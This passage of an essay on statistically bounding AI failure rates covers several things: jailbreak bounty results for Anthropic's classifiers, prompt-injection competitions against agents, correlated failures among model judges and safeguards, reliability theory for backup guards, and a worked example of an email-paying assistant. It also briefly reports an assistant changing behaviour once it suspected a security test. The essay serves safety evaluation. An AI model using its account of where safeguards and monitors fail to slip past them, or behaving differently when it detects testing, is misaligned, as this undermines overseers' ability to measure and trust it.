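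Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first test in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Over two months, they tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report.

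Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported data. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none contained more than five answers in full detail.

If the 183 participants were independent, the upper bound on the chance that a similar person would succeed with similar effort is 1.6%. Participants worked for about 26 hours on average, but some worked much longer than others, so this bound applies to the group's mix of effort rather than to a fixed number of hours. If the success rate per hour was constant, its upper bound is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours.

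Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a second test, a public demonstration in February 2025. It used a revised system and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline universal.

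This result was consistent with the earlier bound. At one success per 1,600 hours, attackers would find about 2.3 universal jailbreaks in 3,700 hours. The result also fits Littlewood and Strigini's survival formula. After 4,720 hours without a success, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the same system a 56% chance of surviving another 3,700 hours (4,720 / (4,720 + 3,700)), which leaves a 44% chance of at least one universal jailbreak in that time.

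But the demonstration tested a revised system. The prototype had refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for practical use, and Anthropic had since changed the classifiers to refuse far fewer harmless requests. Participants could also use an automatic grader to quickly check whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to learn this. The late successes may reflect learning, but the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day could also have drawn more effort.

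Whether the first test found a universal jailbreak depends on what counts as the system. One report seemed at first to contain such a jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. They excluded it because the classifier itself had worked. A customer of the complete service would count it as a failure, and counting one success among 183 participants raises the bound from 1.6% to 2.6%. Littlewood and colleagues had argued for defining the system broadly in security, so that it includes even the staff whom an attacker might bribe.

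*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, January 2026) reported on a newer version. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, less than half the effort of the first test, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. The survival formula gives this version a 31% chance of lasting another 3,700 hours, although an observer who knew about the improvements might reasonably give it a higher chance.

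Many public safety claims don't state the effort behind them as prominently. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable. The summary doesn't give the number of testers or their hours, both of which a reader needs to turn this statement into a bound.

### What large competitions found

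Public competitions collect many more successful attacks, so they can show how success varies with the target and how far attacks spread. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, whose sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as customer support and finance. They tried to make AI agents break stated policies, for example by revealing private data. Automated graders judged the attempts, and experts heard appeals.

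Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. They succeeded against every model on every kind of target behaviour. The prize fund of $171,800 works out at less than $3 per success, though this excludes the value of participants' time.

The success rate again depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The competition divided successful attacks by user sessions, which gave an average of 12.7%. The average was 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% for *indirect* prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach the agent through outside material such as a web page or email. For an agent that reads customers' emails, the 27.1% figure is more relevant.

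The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries produced them for nearly all behaviours on most models. Some of this success was to be expected, because many of the attacks had already worked on the same models. But they also worked well on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. The 3% bound from 100 separate attackers would not hold against a collection like this.

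Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on others. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade will improve security. The organisers warn that OpenAI's o3 may have an inflated failure rate because it joined late, after participants had had time to practise on other models. Two models' results are therefore comparable only if they faced attackers with similar experience.

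A later competition found similar weaknesses in newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The overall success rate was about 3.2%, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. The average participant made 586 attempts, and that many independent attempts at a 0.5% success rate would have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

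Tests of Claude Opus 4.5 also show that a model has no single success rate under attack. Anthropic tested the model in a web browser with an automated attacker that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts per environment. The table compares the share of successful attempts in four tests.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Public competition | 0.5% |
| Strong attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% |
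| Anthropic's adaptive attacker, model alone | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's adaptive attacker, improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The highest figure is 16 times the lowest. The tests differed in both tasks and attackers, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from each. But using the competition's 0.5% as s in the hostile-share formula could make the estimated failure rate several times too low.

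Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection has continued to improve. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. These comparisons show which model is harder to break, but an operator also needs to know the attack success rate at the number of attempts attackers are likely to make.

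### How far bans and repairs help

The repeated-attempt formula assumes that nobody intervenes. Anthropic objects that a real service could detect and investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness. During the public demonstration, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that participants could attack a fixed system. The demonstration's results may therefore overstate what attackers could do to a service that responds to them.

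A ban after a failed attempt can help a great deal. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d, the chance that an attacker succeeds before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) · d).

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before a ban. Without bans, 1,000 independent attempts would give a 99% chance. But an attacker who can open 15 accounts has a better than even chance, so the benefit of bans depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Bans also affect innocent users. If the monitor wrongly bans one customer for every 10,000 ordinary messages, a pharmacy that handles a million messages a year will ban about 100 innocent customers.

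Monitoring has more chances to stop an attacker who needs many successes. As an illustration, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous process. If the steps are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process. An attacker who can retry failed steps will do better. A ban comes too late if a single success is enough to do the harm, as when a chatbot reveals a patient's records.

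Attackers can also practise where the operator can't see them. The 1993 definition of effort already included learning on "an entirely different system". The 2025 competition showed that attacks often transfer between models, so monitoring the target may catch only the last few attempts. But not all attacks transfer. The 2026 organisers published 95 that worked on a model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, but on none of the closed commercial models. The organisers don't say that these attacks were typical, so we can't tell from them how often practice on an open model is wasted.

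Account bans are least useful against indirect attacks. If an agent reads a hostile email, the account belongs to the agent's user, so a ban would punish the victim. The operator has to detect the hostile material or restrict what an agent may do after reading it.

Rapid repair limits how long an attack keeps working. If 50 people share a working attack on the pharmacy's chatbot and each uses it ten times a day, a repair that takes two days still allows 1,000 failures. If the chatbot gives a million replies a year, those failures alone make its annual failure rate about one in 1,000, which is 500 times the pharmacy's target for dangerous doses. Repair also depends on someone noticing the attack, and a person who uses it rarely and tells nobody may avoid detection for months.

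An operator can measure the combined effect of monitoring, bans and repairs by running a red-team test with all three switched on. The tester would record each participant's total effort, including practice on other models and the cost of new accounts, and the number of harmful replies before each repair. The 3/n rule would then bound the chance that a similar attacker, with similar effort, can defeat the combined safeguards.

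## Safeguards and other evidence when testing falls short

An operator that needs a failure rate lower than its tests can establish can add a second system to catch the model's failures, look for evidence that doesn't come from testing, or change what it asks the model to do. Engineers have tried all of these on conventional software, and they learned early that a second system helps less than they would expect from multiplying the two systems' failure rates.

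### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose a model fails on one input in 1,000, and so does a checker that reviews its replies. The two rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, meaning that the checker is no more likely to fail on inputs where the model fails than on others. The result would then be one undetected failure in a million inputs, apparently established without the three million tests that such a claim would otherwise need.

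*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), an early conference version of the NASA paper, shows how much depends on this assumption. In its example, three separately written versions of a program vote on an answer once a second, and each version is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two are wrong together at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli can only place the chance between zero and about 1%.

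Testing can't easily justify the assumption that versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who then concluded that the versions were independent would claim a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using programs unreliable enough to fail often. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without communicating. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of a million random inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

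*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and kept the 48 that passed 200 preliminary tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

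Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the figure for the group would have been below one.

### Inputs that are hard for both

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the joint failures with an idea from earlier mathematical models. Some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. For two systems A and B, the rate of joint failure is

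p(A) · p(B) + covariance of the two difficulties,

where the covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. On these, the model and the checker each fail 10% of the time, independently, and on all other inputs neither fails. Each then has an overall failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Both fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. The checker misses one in ten of the model's failures, although it fails on only one in 1,000 inputs overall.

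The correlation between the two sets of failures in this example is only about 0.1. In general, if two systems each fail at a low rate p and their failures have correlation r, they fail together at a rate of

p² + r · p · (1 − p) ≈ r · p, when p is much smaller than r.

A correlation of 0.1 therefore limits the improvement to about tenfold, however rarely each system fails alone.

The covariance can also be negative, if the checker fails mainly on inputs where the model rarely fails. Joint failures are then rarer than the product of the two failure rates implies, which is a reason to build the checker differently from the model.

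An operator can test the model and checker together as one system, which avoids having to establish whether they fail independently. The 3/n rule then applies to their joint failure rate. Although the checker makes the service safer, showing a failure rate of at most one in a million still takes three million tests without a failure.

### How often language models fail together

Language models share much of their training data and many training methods, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

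Other measurements also suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of typical human forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent judges, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

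Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. With error rates of about 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of questions. These judges were wrong together on about 5% of questions, 7.7 times as often as independence predicts, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If that correlation also held for rare dangerous replies, which the study didn't test, a second judge would catch fewer than half of the failures the first one missed.

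Leading models shared far fewer errors with weaker open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the amount of independent information. But the enlarged panel's majority vote was right less often than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so a checker that makes different mistakes is of little use if it makes too many.

The most direct evidence on safeguards comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested systems that approve or block an agent's actions before they take effect. One system was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a pattern in the text of the proposed action. The others were language models acting as judges. The table gives the share of 560 dangerous actions that the systems failed to stop.

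| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models from one company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model appear to fail on different actions. However, only seven actions got past both, so the true rate of joint failure could be from 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang stresses that the study did not establish that the two fail independently. Using models from different companies brought no clear benefit.

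The rules also worked only in the areas they covered. They missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions in cloud computing and related fields. Yang then added a set of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rules' overall misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three models would have missed. The study did not test the rules against an attacker, and someone who knows them could write a dangerous action that matches none of them.

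One model in the study referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. The model missed 1.4% of the actions if these referrals count as stopped, and 9.8% if they count as missed. An operator can use the lower figure only if someone reviews the referrals and makes the right decision.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is a much simpler hardwired system, and engineers might reasonably believe that its design has none.

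For such a pair, Littlewood and Rushby multiply two different kinds of probability. One is the main system's failure rate, p(A). The other is the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one input on which it would fail. They prove that

rate of joint failure ≤ p(A) × probability that B is imperfect.

The main system and its backup can fail together only if the main system fails on the current input and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on the input, so the main system's failure on a hard input is no evidence that the backup has a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. This is the worst case, so the true rate of joint failure can't be higher than their bound.

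The pharmacy could build a guard of this kind. Its chatbot already enters each recommended dose in a separate field, so a short program could block any reply whose dose exceeds the maximum in the drug reference. If the chatbot recommends such a dose at most once in 10,000 replies, and the guard has a 1% chance of having a flaw, then the probability that the next reply recommends an excessive dose and gets past the guard is at most one in a million.

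This probability is an average over two very different possibilities. In a year with a million replies, there is a 99% chance that the guard is perfect and no excessive dose reaches a customer. There is also a 1% chance that the guard is flawed, in which case up to about 100 excessive doses could get through. An operator that can't tolerate 100 such failures should consider the 1% chance as well as the average.

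The two inputs are uncertain as well. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" from later work by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo. If the pharmacy is 95% confident in its figure for the chatbot and 90% confident in its figure for the guard, it can be 85% confident in the product of the two figures.

### Conditions for relying on a guard

The bound assumes that the two systems have no fault in common. If the chatbot and the guard both use a drug reference that lists the wrong maximum, the chatbot will recommend the wrong dose and the guard will approve it. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such cases with a term C, the probability of a fault that defeats both systems:

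C + (1 − C) × p(A) × probability that B is imperfect.

In their example, C is one in 100,000, the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The total is about two in 100,000, half of it from C. If both systems' figures improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above one in 100,000. They took this value of C from the limit British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common faults, but thought a much smaller value could be plausible for some systems.

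It must also be impossible to override or bypass the guard. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The plane landed safely in Amsterdam. The computer that moved fuel between tanks had been unable to send its commands to the pumps. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Similarly, a spending limit gives no protection if an agent can pay through an account that the limit doesn't cover.

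A claim that a guard is perfect is believable only if the guard is simple and its builders have a precise statement of what it must prevent, along with tests and preferably a proof. If the guard fails even once in those final tests, the claim must be dropped, and Littlewood and Rushby say the guard must then be replaced. Yang's 174 rules cannot qualify because they are known to miss dangerous actions. A permission check is a better candidate because it doesn't have to recognise danger. If an agent's account has no permission to delete the company's database, the wording of the command makes no difference. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, for guards that fall slightly short of perfection, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

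Attackers weaken this bound but don't eliminate it. If they can make the chatbot recommend any dose they like, p(A) rises to 1. A perfect guard would still stop them every time, so the bound becomes the probability that the guard is imperfect, which is 1% in the pharmacy's case. Testing on ordinary customers can't provide similar assurance against attackers, even if the chatbot passes every test.

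Many harms have no simple test. The pharmacy's guard can compare two numbers, but it can't detect when a reassuring tone will keep someone from calling an ambulance. A short program also couldn't reliably recognise a misleading summary, a subtle security hole in new code, or instructions for a weapon written in unfamiliar words. Actions that are harmless one at a time can add up to harm. A limit of £50 per order won't stop an agent from placing 1,000 orders, so the operator needs a limit on the total too.

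Guards also block some answers they should allow. A hospital specialist may have good reason to prescribe more than the usual maximum, and the pharmacy's guard would reject the correct answer. Littlewood and Rushby count such errors as a separate kind of failure, with its own rate and consequences.

### Turning confidence into a failure probability

During the licensing of Sizewell B, some people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident the main software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, they could safely treat a failure rate below one in 1,000 as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, examines when such reasoning is valid.

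Suppose an expert believes that a system's failure rate is at most y, with a doubt of x, and will say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability that the next use fails is then

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

With 95% confidence in a failure rate of one in a million, the doubt x is 0.05 and the result is 5.0001%. Almost all of that comes from the doubt, so strengthening the claim to one in a billion would barely change it. To guarantee a failure probability of no more than one in 1,000, an expert who claims one in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident in that claim.

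A system that always fails would fail its first test, so tests without failures quickly lower the upper limit on the failure probability. In one of the paper's examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. The failure probability is then guaranteed to be at most 1.05% before any testing and at most 0.057% after 50 tests without failures, provided that the tests are representative and the grader makes no mistakes.

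The same formula can be applied to a language model. If an expert starts with 95% confidence in a failure rate of one in a million and then sees 20,000 clean tests, the worst-case probability that the next use fails is about two in a million. An observer who initially considered all failure rates equally likely would put it at about 50 in a million after the same tests. The whole difference comes from the expert's earlier confidence. That confidence must rest on other evidence, because using the 20,000 tests to justify it would count them twice.

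Under this method, the guaranteed probability of failure can never fall below the original claim y, however many tests the system passes. Bishop and colleagues show that it can fall below y if the expert also gives some probability to the system being perfect, because each further test passed makes perfection more likely relative to a small failure rate.

This solution suits a simple guard but not a language model that samples its replies, because such a model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. Unless the operator removes the unlikely tokens before sampling, any forbidden sentence has some chance of appearing.

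### What other evidence can add for a language model

Safety standards for conventional software rely heavily on development practices such as careful specifications, code reviews and independent checks. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that these practices aim to avoid and remove faults altogether. Following them is therefore evidence that a program may have no faults, but it gives little indication of whether a program with faults fails once in 10,000 uses or once in a million.

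Process evidence is therefore weak for a language model, which nobody expects to be perfect. To estimate a failure rate from it, a developer would need a record of many models built the same way, with their failure rates measured in use. Even then, the record might not apply to the next model, since updates that raise average accuracy can also break tasks the old version handled. Good process can still make the other evidence more trustworthy, for example by keeping test questions out of the training data.

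Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its outputs. Their work can direct testers to likely weaknesses and has revealed when a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Finding one mechanism that causes failures is not enough to bound the failure rate, because the researcher would also have to rule out all the others. The methods described earlier for estimating a failure rate from internal activity, without finding a failing input, had been tried only on models with up to four layers.

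Formal proof requires a mathematical definition of failure, which is possible for a dose above the listed maximum but not for advice that is unsafe for a particular customer. The search through a model's possible replies, described earlier, gives proven bounds on a failure rate, but only for one prompt at a time, and they are mostly lower bounds.

Proof is more useful for the software around the model and for some of the model's outputs. Engineers can prove that a permission check does what its specification requires. If a model writes a program or a mathematical argument together with a formal proof, a small checking program can accept or reject the proof, so the user does not have to trust the model. The remaining risk is that the specification is wrong or the checker has a fault. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be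 false, so there is little basis for estimating that risk.

Evidence can also come from experience in use. The standard IEC 61508 accepts evidence that a component is "proven in use", but the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* warns that the conditions for this are almost impossible for software to meet. The software and its conditions of use must stay exactly the same, and someone must notice every failure. A popular chatbot can have millions of conversations in a day, which provides enough data. But its developer may change it within weeks, and many users who receive a wrong answer will never know it was wrong.

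Different kinds of evidence can still be dependent. If the pharmacy's test results and its expert review use the same mistaken definition of a dangerous dose, they will agree and both be wrong. A British defence standard recommended supporting a safety claim with two different lines of argument, but gave no guidance on how much confidence the second adds.

### Whether to require a number

Regulators have to decide what to do when no one can demonstrate the failure rate they want. In civil aviation, they have long certified software based on how its makers developed it. The DO-178B guidelines set stricter procedures for more critical software without requiring a measured failure rate.

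Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that the large amount of safety-critical software in use shows that this approach works. Some experts also oppose numerical targets on principle. According to Littlewood and Strigini, they believe that no one can put a number on the risk from design faults, and that requiring one wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others have cited the 1993 calculations as support, arguing that if a rate of one failure in a billion hours can't be demonstrated, regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration.

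Littlewood and Strigini reject that conclusion. To choose between two development processes, a regulator has to ask which one leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system before it goes into use, they consider this a benefit of the method. They also found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what failure rate its recommended practices justify.

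Ashmore says a figure for software reliability is useful because it helps engineers work on the right risks. Suppose a system fails if a mechanical part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The part's failure probability is one in 100,000 and the backup's is one in 100. Engineers who can't measure the program's reliability sometimes enter an absurdly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the single part look like the main risk. If the program's true figure is one in 100 and the failures are independent, the program and its backup fail together once in 10,000 times. That is ten times as often as the part fails, so engineers who concentrated on the part would be working on the smaller risk. Even so, Ashmore doubts that standards will ever require a figure, because some software can't be tested well enough to provide one.

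The argument for certifying a system by its development process alone is weaker for language models than in aviation, because there is no comparable history linking how models are built to how safe they are in use. Rates of common failures are also easier to measure. Tens of thousands of short test queries cost a few hundred dollars even on a top model, so developers can't cite the cost of running tests as a reason for not reporting these rates, although grading may be expensive. The argument for relying on process is stronger for failure rates around one in a billion, because any estimate would mostly reflect what someone believed before testing.

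The remaining choice is to accept a weaker target and restrict the system's use. At Sizewell B, the main software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and later testing supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

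Butler and Finelli did not find it very appealing to weaken a requirement or to claim that a system meets it without measurements. Littlewood and Strigini were more willing to relax a requirement, at least early in a system's life, because people would then have to debate openly how much risk is acceptable. Requirements have often become stricter instead. The whole protection system at Sizewell B had to fail less than once in ten million demands. Twenty years later, the requirement for a proposed British reactor was one in a billion, although methods for demonstrating such reliability had not improved to match.

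The pharmacy could apply the same idea by limiting how many dose questions its chatbot answers and sending the rest to a pharmacist. Suppose it can afford to have experts grade only 3,000 dose answers, and all are safe. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is then one per 1,000 dose questions. Since the pharmacy will tolerate two dangerous doses a year, it can let the chatbot answer 2,000 dose questions in the first year, a tenth of the 20,000 its customers ask.

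If experts check all those answers and find no failures, the clean record grows to 5,000 and the limit can rise to about 3,300 questions in the second year. If this continued, the chatbot could take over all the dose questions after five years. But the record would have to restart whenever the model changed, and a model left unchanged for five years will be long out of date.

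## A worked example: what one test budget can bound

A company that makes a reliability claim has to apply all these corrections to the same test results. In this invented example, a company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email and pays their bills. A failure is a payment the customer did not authorise, and the failure rate is the probability that one incoming email leads to such a payment. The assistant handles each email with no memory of earlier ones. The company has $1.2 million for testing. It plans to spend $1 million on ten million automated runs with a simulated bank, and $200,000 on 100 attack sessions, each by a different expert working alone.

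### Checking the prices

The plan allows 10 cents per run, which is realistic for short tasks in late 2026. Uchibeke's *APort Vault* (2026) replayed thousands of attacks on simulated payment agents, using about 4,400 input tokens and 970 output tokens per run. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, such a run costs about 7 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, and grading it as Uchibeke did would add about 4 cents. OpenAI's half-price rates would cut the total to about 6 cents.

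Longer tasks cost more to run. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, and the average cost per task ranged from 7 cents for GPT-6 Luna to $1.97 for Claude Fable 5.1. Luna made a payment or budget error in about a third of its tasks, so rejecting it would take far fewer than ten million runs. Claude Fable 5.2 made no such errors but cost $1.43 per task, so $1 million would buy only about 700,000 runs.

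The plan also allows $2,000 per expert session. *Adversary simulation, 2026* (2026), an anonymous price guide, puts a senior specialist at $2,500 to $3,500 a day, so $2,000 pays for about five hours. The security firm TrustedSec gives a typical price of $40,000 to $80,000 for a full attack exercise against a mid-size company, so the budget for a hundred sessions would cover at most five exercises. A hundred separate experts support a much tighter statistical bound than five teams, although a team with several weeks may find attacks that none of the experts would find in five hours.

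### From 0.3 to 1,020 failures per million emails

Suppose that no run or expert session ends in an unauthorised payment. The table applies the corrections in order, and each row includes all the corrections above it.

| Correction | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10 million runs | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 |
| The grader catches 90% of failures | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 |
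| The effective sample is 50 times smaller | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 17 |
| 0.1% of emails are of untested kinds | 1.02 × 10⁻³ | 1,017 |
| One email in 10,000 is an attack, and up to 3% of attacks succeed | 1.02 × 10⁻³ | 1,020 |

The last bound is about 3,400 times the first. For a customer who receives 50 emails a day, the first would allow one unauthorised payment in about 180 years, and the last would allow 19 a year.

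The grader is necessary because the bank's records show where the money went but not whether the customer agreed to the payment. A fake invoice in a real supplier's name, for example, can produce a payment that looks normal. The grader caught all 30 unauthorised payments the company planted to test it, which supports a sensitivity of 90%. Uchibeke could check two model graders against payment records, and one caught 99.1% of the confirmed failures while the other caught 64.4%. Even the weaker one would raise the first bound only from 0.3 to 0.47 per million. The better one raised three false alarms in more than 220,000 runs. At that rate, ten million runs would produce about 135 false alarms for people to review.

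The company built its tests by making 50 variants of each of 200,000 real emails. The third row takes the cautious approach and counts only the original emails. This fiftyfold reduction is not extreme. Uchibeke reports 69,297 runs without a forbidden payment, which would bound the failure rate at 0.0043% if the runs were independent. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions with human attackers, so he quotes a bound of 0.38% per session, which is 88 times weaker.

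If only the original emails count, the company could have run each of them once, for $20,000, and reached the same bound of 17 per million. Spending the other $980,000 may reveal faults to repair, but it does not lower the bound.

The fourth row covers kinds of email that the tests left out, such as those with handwritten invoices or voice messages attached, and kinds that nobody thought of. These emails are very unlikely to all trigger unauthorised payments, but the tests provide no evidence against that.

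The 3% in the last row is the upper bound from 100 expert sessions without a successful attack. It applies to a whole five-hour session, in which an expert can send many emails, so using it for each hostile email is cautious. Published results for leading models are in the same range. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% if the scenarios are independent. On another test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

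Counting emails instead of attackers would have given a much lower figure, as a real test of an email assistant shows. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited strangers to make an assistant reveal a secret. None of 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders succeeded, which would give a bound of 0.075% per email or 0.19% per sender. But the assistant had a memory, and after about 500 emails it noted that the volume suggested a security exercise and began to skip messages that looked like attacks. The later emails were therefore not independent tests, and they did not imitate normal use well. The count later reached 6,000 without a leak, but the programmer Willison (2026) warned that this gave "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker.

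### Which figures the company measured

The company measured the clean runs, the grader's performance on the 30 planted failures, and the expert sessions. It had to judge the untested share, the hostile share, and whether next year's emails and attackers will resemble the ones in the tests. About 98% of the final bound comes from the untested share, so the bound is almost entirely a judgement, even after ten million runs.

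The bounds on the automated runs, the expert sessions and the grader's sensitivity each have 95% confidence, but their risks of being wrong add up, so the three hold together with only 85% confidence. To restore 95% for the total, the company can allow each bound a one-in-60 risk of being wrong. This raises the total only from 1,020 to about 1,027 per million, because the largest term isn't one of the three.

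No confidence level covers the judgements. The company could replace one of them with a measurement by having people inspect 3,000 randomly chosen real emails. If they found none of an untested kind, the untested share would be at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. This would add a fourth bound to the calculation, and it would depend on the inspectors recognising an untested kind of email.

### Where more testing would help

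The next table changes one part of the plan at a time. The company still makes 50 variants of each original email in every row except the last.

| Change | Failures per million emails |
|---|---|
| None | 1,020 |
| Ten times as many runs, for another $9 million | 1,005 |
| Runs cost $1.43 each, so $1 million buys 700,000 | 1,241 |
| Someone publishes an attack that always works | 1,117 |
| The untested share falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | 520 |
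| The company runs 200 independent clean tests on the untested kinds | 36 |

Ten times as many runs lower the bound by 1.5%, while halving the untested share lowers it by 49%. The untested emails, which contain handwritten invoices, need few tests, as the last row shows. If the same grader finds no failures in 200 of them, the bound on their failure rate is 1.7%. Since they make up only 0.1% of all emails, they then add at most 17 failures per million emails. Collecting those 200 emails would cost more than running the tests, but far less than $9 million.

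The company can do this only for kinds of email it can name. For the rest, it could add a program that lets the assistant make payments only in response to emails in tested languages and file formats, and sends all other emails to a person. Once the company has limited the untested share, attackers matter more. A published attack that always works would add about 97 failures per million, nearly three times the 36 in the last row.

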